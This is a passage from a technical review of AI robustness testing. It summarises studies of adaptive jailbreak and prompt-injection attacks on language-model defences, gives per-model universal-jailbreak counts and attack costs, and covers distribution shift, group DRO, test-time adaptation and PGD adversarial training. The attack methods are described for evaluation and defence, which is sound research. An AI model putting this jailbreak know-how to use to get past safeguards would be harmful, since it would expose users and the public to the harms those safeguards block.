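The strongest evidence against relying on fixed attacks comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025). For each of 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their designers' own tests. The table lists the rates under adaptive attack in the same order as the defences.

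| Type of defence | Defences | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95%, above 95%, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | 100%, 95% |

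Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues used each defence's original test where they could, so the tasks differ and readers can't use the table to rank the defences.

The adaptive rates are the share of targets on which an attack eventually succeeded, not the share of attempts that succeeded. When the attacker was a trained model, for instance, it had 32 sessions of five rounds for each target. The researchers allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The jump from 1% to 95% therefore reflects both adapting and trying many more times.

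The results for MELON come closer to isolating how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. A search program with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. With full knowledge of the defence, it succeeded 95% of the time, so its failure rate fell from 24% to 5%.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges, which covered several defences and models. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time and people 100% of the time. The human figure pools all participants' successes, so it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program. But a developer who had run only the program would have found no successful attack in nearly a third of these scenarios.

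People find errors in language models more reliably than automated attacks do, whereas simple programs far outperform people against image classifiers. A program can change a pixel by a tiny amount and measure the effect, but changing one word can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. Automated search on text also takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues cite one well-known method that uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce one short string. The computation required helps explain why many researchers reuse fixed collections of old attacks instead.

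Nasr and colleagues mainly advise designers to try hard to break their own defence before publishing it, then make it easy for others to try. They say human testers should know every detail of the defence. They also say developers shouldn't tune a defence to withstand the particular adaptive attacks in the paper, since these would then become another fixed set of tests. Nasr and colleagues checked their own successful attacks by hand, because an attacker that optimises for a high score may fool the grader instead of the model.

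They borrow a strict standard from computer security, under which a defence is not robust if even one adaptive attack defeats it. They accept that a defence that fails this standard can still have value, since detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers. A safeguard that raises the time an attack takes from ten minutes to seven hours would fail their test but still stop most people who try.

### Testing whole conversations

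Many safety tests send one message and grade one reply. Anthropic's November paper recommends testing longer conversations, because people often get harmful help gradually. Business Standard describes the company's method, in which one language model plays the user and responds to the tested model's latest reply, so the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails the whole conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate.

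This rule is sensible for serious harms, since the user keeps what the model has already provided even if it later refuses. But it makes the failure rate depend on the length of the conversation. A model with an independent 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn would fail 18% of ten-turn conversations. Two tests that use this rule are comparable only if their conversations are about equally long.

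In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how much extra rounds help an attacker. Their 2026 benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an AI agent. The attacker sees the agent's earlier responses and can change its approach, while the agent remembers nothing from earlier rounds. The attack success rate was 0% to 1% counting only the first round, and 8.3% to 19.0% counting all 15.

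A tester who stopped after one round would have seen almost no problem. But the rise in success rate doesn't show how much the attackers gained from adapting. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 14% of the time, which is in the middle of the range that Jain and colleagues found. To measure the gain from adapting, testers would need to compare these attackers with one that also makes 15 attempts but ignores the responses.

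Their results also depended heavily on the choice of attacker. Combining three leading models as attackers uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model. The attacks had little textual similarity to those in existing benchmarks, which suggests that a fixed set of attacks would have missed many of them.

Models with similar overall scores could have very different weaknesses. Attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a difference too small to separate the two. In one scenario, however, the rate was 60% for Opus and 7% for GPT-5.4. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, 36% to 80% and 1% to 30%, but they don't overlap. The order of the models also varied greatly between scenarios. Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all the rankings agree and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.21. A company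 choosing a model to read its email would therefore learn more from a test on email than from the overall ranking.

### How current models compare

Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. They broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and combined these into complete attacks, which they call variants. They drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Testing every variant on every request would have cost too much, so they began with small samples and kept only the variants that did well. The table gives the results for the four newest models, which they tested in July 2026.

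| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be explained by sampling chance. An attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can try another company's model, so the robustness of Claude and GPT protects the public less than it would if every model were as hard to break.

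The raw counts understate the expert's contribution, because the expert pool was half the size of the random one. Against Grok, 77% of expert variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of random variants. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. These figures may still understate what a skilled attacker could do, because the expert hadn't tailored the variants to any particular model. The $58 and $278 estimates assume an attacker who chooses at random, and someone with experience would probably spend less.

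In the technical report, the $58 attack on Grok had to succeed in only one of the five domains, and most jailbreaks from the random search worked in just one. FAR.AI's announcement overstates this result by saying the attack worked in every domain. For cyber attacks alone, the estimated cost against Grok was $24.

A newer model can be safer in one domain without being safer in others. The expert variants included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number for Grok 4.5 was about the same or higher.

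Gray Swan's tracker has more recent results, including tests of chemical and biological safeguards on 54 models. The figures below, from reports dated 17 and 18 November 2026, give the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt. An attempt in these tests can run over several turns, unlike in Gray Swan's competitions, where it is a single message.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
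|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If every chemical request had the same 1.4% chance of breaking Astra's safeguards, an attacker who tried each one up to 15 times would succeed on about 19% of them. The true figure is probably lower, because requests vary in difficulty. These results don't contradict FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak for an earlier OpenAI model, because an attack can succeed occasionally while working on far fewer than 75% of the requests in a domain.

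For prompt injection, Gray Swan instead measures the share of cases in which at least one of up to 15 attacks succeeded. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports shares ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, these figures would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attempt. Argon's 2.3% is not comparable with the 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol in the table above, because both the attacks and the number of attempts differ.

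Davies's figures are older than FAR.AI's, but they cover attackers who look for new methods, and FAR.AI's test did not. His team took ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Part of the difference is that an existing attack worked on the first model, but having to find a new one for the second is also a sign of progress. As of December 2025, the team had still broken every model it had tried.

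Even for a single model, the time needed varied by subject, from ten minutes for other harmful requests to about five hours for biological misuse. Davies attributes the difference to developers investing in defences for a narrow set of dangerous subjects, for example with separate classifiers such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He reports much less progress where attackers can alter a model's weights directly, because they can then remove its safeguards.

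Davies used data from a competition run with Gray Swan to compare models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a benchmark he uses as a rough measure of capability. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but GPQA scores explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). Even this weak correlation may arise because the companies with the most capable models can also afford to spend more on safeguards. The result is good evidence against waiting for greater capability alone to make models robust.

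### Errors in the grading

FAR.AI checked its automatic grader against people's judgements of 600 attempts. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If an attack really works on a share $p$ of requests, and these error rates apply to it, its expected measured success rate is

$$0.764\,p+0.023\,(1-p)$$

An attack's expected score exceeds 75% only if $p$, the share of requests on which it works, is above 98%. An attack that worked on 90% of requests would have an expected score of 69% and would usually not count as universal. In biology, the grader missed 33% of successes, and at that rate even an attack that worked on every request would have an expected score of 67%.

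These error rates can't apply to every real attack, since the grader did recognise ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3. Much of the sample was also chosen to balance apparent successes and failures, whereas a very strong attack mostly succeeds. The calculation therefore shows the likely direction of the error more reliably than its size. FAR.AI's counts are probably too low, particularly in biology, so finding no biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears.

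According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that a language model used as a judge may rate a harmful reply as safe because it includes a warning. Such judges may also favour long replies or models from their own developer. Anthropic recommends checking their ratings against those of human experts. FAR.AI compared its grader with human red-teamers who were not specialists in the subjects concerned. They could judge whether a reply was specific and consistent enough to be useful, but not whether the chemistry was right.

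### Results that age, and who pays for them

FAR.AI finished testing its four main models in the week of 13 July 2026. By mid-November, Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. Even when a model is still in use, its developer can change the filters around it without changing the model's name, so an old result may understate or overstate the current protection.

Published attacks also become less useful as tests over time. Timm and colleagues avoided copying public jailbreaks word for word because developers block the ones that circulate widely. A new model may therefore resist a published set of attacks simply because its developer has seen them. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private to keep them out of training data, and uses its competitions as a source of new attacks. This helps, but an attack adapted to one model is no longer adaptive when a tester replays it against the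 next.

Most evaluators depend on developers in some way. Gray Swan ranks leading models publicly and, in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers testing services to their developers. According to iAfrica, the company says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has also built 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, yet an Nvidia model came last on prompt injection. This is some evidence against favouritism, but a commercial relationship could still influence which tests a company develops or when it publishes them.

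Researchers employed by developers can also produce damaging results. Nasr and colleagues included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they broke Google's Model Armor, among other defences. Their employers' interests are relevant, but the results are so large and consistent that bias is unlikely to explain them.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an uneven relationship in which outside evaluators work without uniform rules. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Such access could let testers study the safeguards in detail, as Nasr and colleagues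 recommend, but the company being assessed still decides who gets it.

### What a failed attack leaves open

None of the 1,000 random variants was a universal jailbreak, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about one in 334. Timm and colleagues could have built more than 100 million valid variants from their 67 building blocks, so some 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist without any appearing in the sample. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number less likely, because expert variants did far better than random ones against the weaker models, but they can't rule it out.

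Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that repeatedly query the live model to find a weakness, because of the cost of such attacks. They noted that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so the omission matters most for the two models with no known universal jailbreak. The $14,000 estimate applies to an attacker who keeps drawing at random from FAR.AI's collection, and an adaptive attacker might need much more or much less.

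## Making models work on more varied inputs

When a model fails a test for natural shift, its developers can change its training data, the objective that training minimises, the trained weights, or how the model behaves in use. They can broaden the data without predicting the shift, but some objectives work only if someone has already identified the groups of cases that the model might handle badly.

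### Broader training data

Taori and colleagues (2020) found that the larger and more varied training sets they tested brought only small gains under natural shift, but almost all of their models had been trained on ImageNet at some stage. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) warned against generalising from such models. They tested CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the web.

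CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training moves an image's numbers towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, the user writes out the possible classes in words, and CLIP picks the class whose numbers are nearest to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the task. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shift by up to 75%.

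CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the mix of images, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the matching objective. Earlier work had largely ruled out the number of images, because training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

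To isolate the role of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on the photographs with this text and others on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both kinds had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. In a second experiment, they trained a CLIP model on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. It scored 37.9% on ImageNet and 19.9% on average under distribution shift. Another model learned first from the same images without captions, then from labels the researchers made by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%.

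The mix of images therefore seems to explain most of CLIP's gain. Captions help indirectly, because developers who train on them don't need consistent labels and so can assemble a varied collection of images more easily. This conclusion is less certain for the most accurate models, because the experimental models were far less accurate than CLIP, a limitation that *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also notes.

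*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models in the paper's tests, except under natural shifts. CLIP also classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. They concluded that CLIP did little to address the underlying brittleness and depended instead on its training data being large enough to leave nothing unfamiliar, which they called a naive hope.

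A more recent test was more favourable than those older results. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) showed that web-scale collections already contain the noise, blur and compression found in ImageNet-C. They therefore designed six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people on them. The best model did about as well as the best person on three distortions and much better on the other three. Broad training therefore seems to help models handle some new kinds of distortion, although the evidence that these distortions were absent from the web-trained models' data is indirect.

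### Altered copies of the training data

Data augmentation makes training data more varied by altering pictures the developers already have. It is a natural response to tests like ImageNet-C, in which blur or noise causes many new errors. However, networks trained on blurred and noisy pictures tend to memorise those particular alterations and remain fragile to others.

*AugMix* (2019) describes one way to reduce this problem. For each training picture, a program applies several random chains of simple alterations and blends the results. The blending adds variety while keeping the picture recognisable, whereas one long chain can quickly ruin it. Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

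$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x),f(x'),f(x'')\big)$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on the original picture $x$. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities differ between the original and two altered copies, $x'$ and $x''$. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. If the model gives "dog" 90% on the original and 50% on a copy, the loss goes up even if "dog" is the top answer both times.

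Such methods raised scores on ImageNet-C, but the gains rarely carried over to the unaltered photographs in Taori and colleagues' tests. According to Li, Klein and colleagues, a 2021 study by Mintun and colleagues concluded that augmentations worked well on ImageNet-C only because they resembled its corruptions.

In the LAION-C experiments, researchers fine-tuned one model on 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions as the test. Its average accuracy over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6%. Accuracy on undistorted pictures stayed above 99%. The researchers ran this experiment only to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify, and they suspect that the model used cues a person wouldn't. They don't recommend this fine-tuning as a way to make models robust in general. It can still be sensible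 for a developer who knows which distortions to expect, for example from a camera that compresses its images heavily.

### Cases that people write to fool the model

Altering text at random often changes its meaning, so researchers have asked people to find inputs that a model gets wrong. Stress tests had shown that models for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, relied on shortcuts such as shared words. In response, Nie and colleagues created the Adversarial NLI dataset in 2020. Each writer received a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and had to write a sentence for which that answer was right but the model gave another. Writers could see the model's answer and try again, and other people checked the sentences that the model got wrong.

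The researchers then trained a stronger model on data that included the new cases and had writers repeat the process with it, for three rounds in all. Dynabench, a web platform that Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, applied the same method to several language tasks.

People trying to fool a model can find failures that nobody would have thought to put on a checklist. But their examples reflect the errors of one particular model, as with ImageNet-A, and may not resemble what its users write. It is also hard to measure how much training on these examples helps. The second model in Adversarial NLI was harder for people to fool than the first, but it had a better base model as well as more training data.

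In related work from 2026, fine-tuning a robot policy on the LIBERO-Pro2.0 demonstrations helped mainly with obstacles. A higher average score can therefore hide how much work remains for the next round of data collection.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises average loss, so a group that makes up 10% of the data has only 10% of the influence. Tests that score each group separately can show that such a group does badly. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off. If $R_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$ of a model with weights $\theta$, the objective is

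$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ R_g(\theta)$$

In practice, the algorithm gives each group an importance $q_g$, with all the importances adding up to 1. It alternates between adjusting the model to reduce $\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$ and giving more importance to groups with high losses:

$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta R_g(\theta)}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta R_h(\theta)}}$$

The number $\eta$ controls how quickly the importances change.

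The pneumonia detector could use either the X-ray machine's mark or the lungs. Let $w$, between 0 and 1, be how much it relies on the mark. The mark is right for 90% of the training patients and wrong for the other 10%. Suppose the loss is $(1-w)^2$ for the first group and $w^2+0.2$ for the second, where the 0.2 reflects patients who are hard to diagnose whatever the detector does. The table compares three ways of choosing $w$. The last column is for a third hospital, where the mark is right half the time.

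| Training | $w$ | Loss, mark right | Loss, mark wrong | Average, training hospitals | Average, third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Both groups count equally | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Group DRO | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Suppose group DRO starts from the ordinary solution with both importances at 50%. With $\eta=1$, one update changes them to 27% and 73%. The next steps therefore mostly reduce the second group's loss by lowering $w$. If $w$ falls so far that the first group's loss becomes the larger one, the first group's importance grows again. The two groups balance at $w=0.4$, where both losses are 0.36.

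With group DRO, the average loss can't exceed 0.36, whatever the future mix of these two groups. But the loss on patients like those in the training data more than triples, from 0.11 to 0.36. Counting the groups equally does slightly better at the third hospital, so group DRO is most useful when nobody knows what the mix will be.

Group DRO can do harm if a group's loss is high for reasons the model can't fix, such as unreliable labels. If the 0.2 in the example were 1.2, group DRO would set $w=0$, which would lower the second group's loss from 2.01 to 1.2 but raise the first group's from 0.01 to 1. The method also requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and it gives no guarantee for a group that nobody listed.

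Large networks pose another problem for group DRO because they can fit every training example. The worst group's training loss is then close to zero, so group DRO has almost nothing to correct, even if the group does badly on new data. Sagawa and colleagues described this problem in 2020 and overcame it by stopping training early or strengthening the penalty on large weights. They reported that the worst group's accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

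Developers often want a model to work in a setting outside the known groups, such as a new hospital. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) defines this problem, domain generalisation, as learning from a family of training distributions to generalise to unseen ones. Researchers have proposed many specialised training objectives for it. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared a number of them on seven datasets under the same conditions, and none beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. Some of the gains reported in earlier papers probably came from comparison with poorly tuned baselines.

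The benchmarks may also have contributed to the tie. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argued in 2025 that they reward shortcuts. If so, a method designed to ignore shortcuts will gain nothing on them. In the 2026 comparison on Duke's records, the model designed for the worst case declined slowly but had the lowest worst-case AUROC of the models compared.

### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

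Developers often fine-tune a broadly trained model for their own task, which can undo some of its robustness. Radford and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2 but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on a set of sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A.

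A likely explanation is that fine-tuning reinforces any pattern that predicts the new labels, including patterns peculiar to the new dataset, and does nothing to preserve abilities that dataset doesn't require. Radford and colleagues considered this explanation but did not reach a confident answer. Fang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Andreassen and colleagues in which effective robustness declined almost continuously during fine-tuning.

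In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues proposed keeping both sets of weights, the original $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned $\theta_1$, and using a point between them:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" averages the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning. This improved accuracy under shift by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods on five datasets derived from ImageNet, and raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than either of the original two.

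Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces nonsense, because a weight in one has no particular connection with the same weight in the other. A fine-tuned network starts as a copy of the original, so its weights largely keep their roles and the two can be averaged. In a linear model, the simplest case, averaging weights is equivalent to averaging scores. Suppose that on a sketch of a dog, the original model scores "dog" 2 points above "cat", while the fine-tuned model scores it 1 point below. The averaged model then scores "dog" half a point above "cat". On an ordinary photograph, the fine-tuned model may be right by a large enough margin to outweigh the original's mistake. When the two models disagree, averaging works if the one with the right answer has the larger margin.

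Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, tested a related method that uses adapters, which are small networks that adjust the output of a larger model whose own weights stay fixed. Roschkowski trained several adapters independently, with different settings, and averaged their outputs. The adapters can then be merged into a single wider one that gives exactly the same answers. The table shows accuracy for one of the larger CLIP models with six adapters, each trained on four labelled images per class.

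| Test | CLIP alone | One adapter, on average | Six adapters combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.5% | 77.5% | 78.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.9% | 71.3% | 72.4% |
| Sketches | 61.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 75.3% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 87.5% | 88.5% |

One adapter lost 1.2 points on average across the four shifted sets, and combining six adapters recovered 1.1 of those points. The combined adapter still did slightly worse than CLIP alone on every shifted set except ImageNetV2, the one most like ImageNet. A developer whose users mostly send drawings would therefore do better to use CLIP alone.

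### Adapting while in use

Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting a model during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives, so developers don't have to forecast the shift or collect new labels. TENT, a method from 2021, makes the model's predictions more confident by changing a small set of scaling parameters to reduce the predictions' entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability.

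Adapting a model at test time can greatly reduce its errors on corrupted images. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) list error rates for ImageNet-C at its highest severity. An unadapted model misclassified 55.8% of images, compared with 51.0% for TENT, 39.2% for a method from 2025 and 36.1% for their own method. The older figures come from other papers with somewhat different set-ups, so small differences mean little.

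During adaptation, the model can learn from its own mistakes. If fog makes it label slightly too many animals as sheep, adaptation strengthens that tendency, which produces more "sheep" labels to learn from. Eventually the model may give only a few answers, whatever the picture shows. Amar and Lindenbaum monitor this narrowing with the effective number of classes, which is the exponential of the entropy of the model's average recent prediction. The measure is 1,000 if the model uses 1,000 classes equally and 1 if it always gives the same answer.

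Amar and Lindenbaum tested three methods under fast adaptation. In the first, a more slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher, supplies the labels. The second, EATA, learns only from inputs that seem reliable and not redundant. The third is TENT. In the fixed-skew stream, 50 of the 1,000 classes made up about 84% of the images, and which 50 they were changed with each type of corruption. The changing-skew stream also varied how imbalanced the classes were. The last column shows the error after Amar and Lindenbaum added their repair, which prevented every collapse.

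| Method | Stream of images | Runs that collapsed | Average error | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Fixed skew | 2 of 3 | 86.8% | 48.1% |
| EATA | Changing skew | 4 of 8 | 77.0% | 57.0% |
| TENT | Balanced | 3 of 3 | 95.9% | 69.8% |

Collapse also destroyed performance on ordinary images. After its fast runs, TENT misclassified 99.6% of undamaged pictures.

Some of these conditions were extreme. TENT's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 600 times its best value, and EATA's was 60 times a value at which it was stable. The teacher result is more worrying because the learning rate was the same as in the researchers' standard ImageNet-C test, although parts of the teacher changed faster.

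The repair keeps the last 1,024 predictions and rescales them so that every class receives about the same total probability. The model then learns partly from the rescaled predictions. Suppose it gives two pictures probabilities of 90% and 70% for "sheep", and the rest to "goat". The totals are 1.6 for sheep and 0.4 for goat. Scaling both totals to 1, then making each picture's probabilities add up to 100% again, gives 69% and 37% for sheep, so the second picture's training target switches to goat. The extra step added no measurable time and used 10 MB of memory.

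The switch is a mistake if both animals really are sheep. When only 50 classes appeared and adaptation was slow, EATA alone reduced its error from 51.2% to 44.2% over five passes through the images. With the repair, error fell only from 51.6% to 48.7%. When the researchers supplied the true class frequencies instead of assuming equal ones, error with the repair fell to 42.6%, but those frequencies will rarely be available when a system is in use.

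Other methods restore the original weights from time to time. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes an earlier method, RDumb, that does this at fixed intervals, and proposes doing so when predictions concentrate on a few classes. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does worse than the unadapted one. Detecting collapse during use requires some labelled inputs, because a collapsed model can still be confident. In Amar and Lindenbaum's fast runs with the teacher, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 73 percentage points.

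According to *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026), the most realistic of the usual test settings is a stream in which both the conditions and the class frequencies change. Amar and Lindenbaum built their stream artificially from ImageNet-C, and they acknowledge that they still need to test their method on natural streams. A hospital or farm could run such a test by replaying last month's images in their original order.

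### Repairs that fit the benchmark

Researchers judged many of these repairs on ImageNet and a few datasets derived from it. A team that keeps whatever raises those scores may fit its methods to the tests without training on them. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly consulted full validation sets while developing CLIP, and that their main collection of 27 datasets was "undeniably co-adapted" with it. They also searched for test images in CLIP's training data. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Copied images were therefore probably a minor problem, but a search for copies can't detect design choices that happened to suit the tests.

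On LAION-C, the best models matched or beat people on distortions that were probably absent from their training data, which is evidence that the progress does not come only from fitting old benchmarks. Many models that had reached similar scores on ImageNet-C differed widely on LAION-C, so the older benchmark could no longer distinguish well between them.

Developers can check how far a repair generalises by leaving one kind of shift out of the training data. If a detector fails in blur, snow and low light, they can train it on blurred and snowy pictures, test it in low light, and then repeat this with each of the other two left out. If accuracy improves only in the conditions used for training, the repair may still be worth having where those conditions are common, but there is little reason to expect it to help in others, such as fog. Once the developers have trained on all three, they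 will need a fourth condition to test whether the repair generalises.

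## Training models to resist attacks

Attackers will search a finished model for weaknesses that its training missed, so developers try to make the same search part of training. In adversarial training, a program attacks the model as it trains, and the model learns from the inputs that fool it.

### A search inside the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss an attacker could cause there:

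$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the developer's. If the loss were near zero for every permitted change, no permitted attack could succeed. Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with a search called projected gradient descent, or PGD. For each training image, the program does the following:

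1. It starts from a random point near the image, within the permitted limits.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening each pixel a little would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It moves any pixel that has gone past the limit back to the limit (the projection).
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
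5. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the altered image, keeping the original correct label.

With step size $\alpha$ and projection $\Pi$, steps 2 and 3 are

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big)\Big)$$

For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and searched in seven steps of 2. A pixel with a value of 100 could range from 92 to 108. If the search started it at 103 and brightening raised the loss, it would go to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection would bring it back to 108.

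Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed, although new weights may change which alteration is worst. A theorem by Danskin justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training. The search also seemed reliable. When Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme values. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would do little better. Their evidence covers only this family of attacks and does not prove that no worse alteration exists.

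The table shows their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under several attacks.

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| Altered to fool a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| Altered to fool another adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| Altered to fool this model, 1 step | 56.1% |
| Altered to fool this model, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Altered to fool this model, 20 steps | 45.8% |

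The model failed more than half the time on images made specifically to fool it. This was still a large improvement, since an attacker can usually reduce an undefended model's accuracy to zero. A tester who tried only images made to fool an undefended copy would have thought the problem nearly solved.

### Why weak or old attacks make poor training data

A one-step attack takes much less computation than PGD, but training on it works poorly at this size of change. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle those particular alterations, but did badly on ordinary images and had no resistance to PGD. A single step produces such a narrow range of alterations that a network can learn to recognise them without becoming more stable. The problem largely disappears for very small changes, because the loss is close to linear and one step finds nearly the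 same alteration as many steps would.

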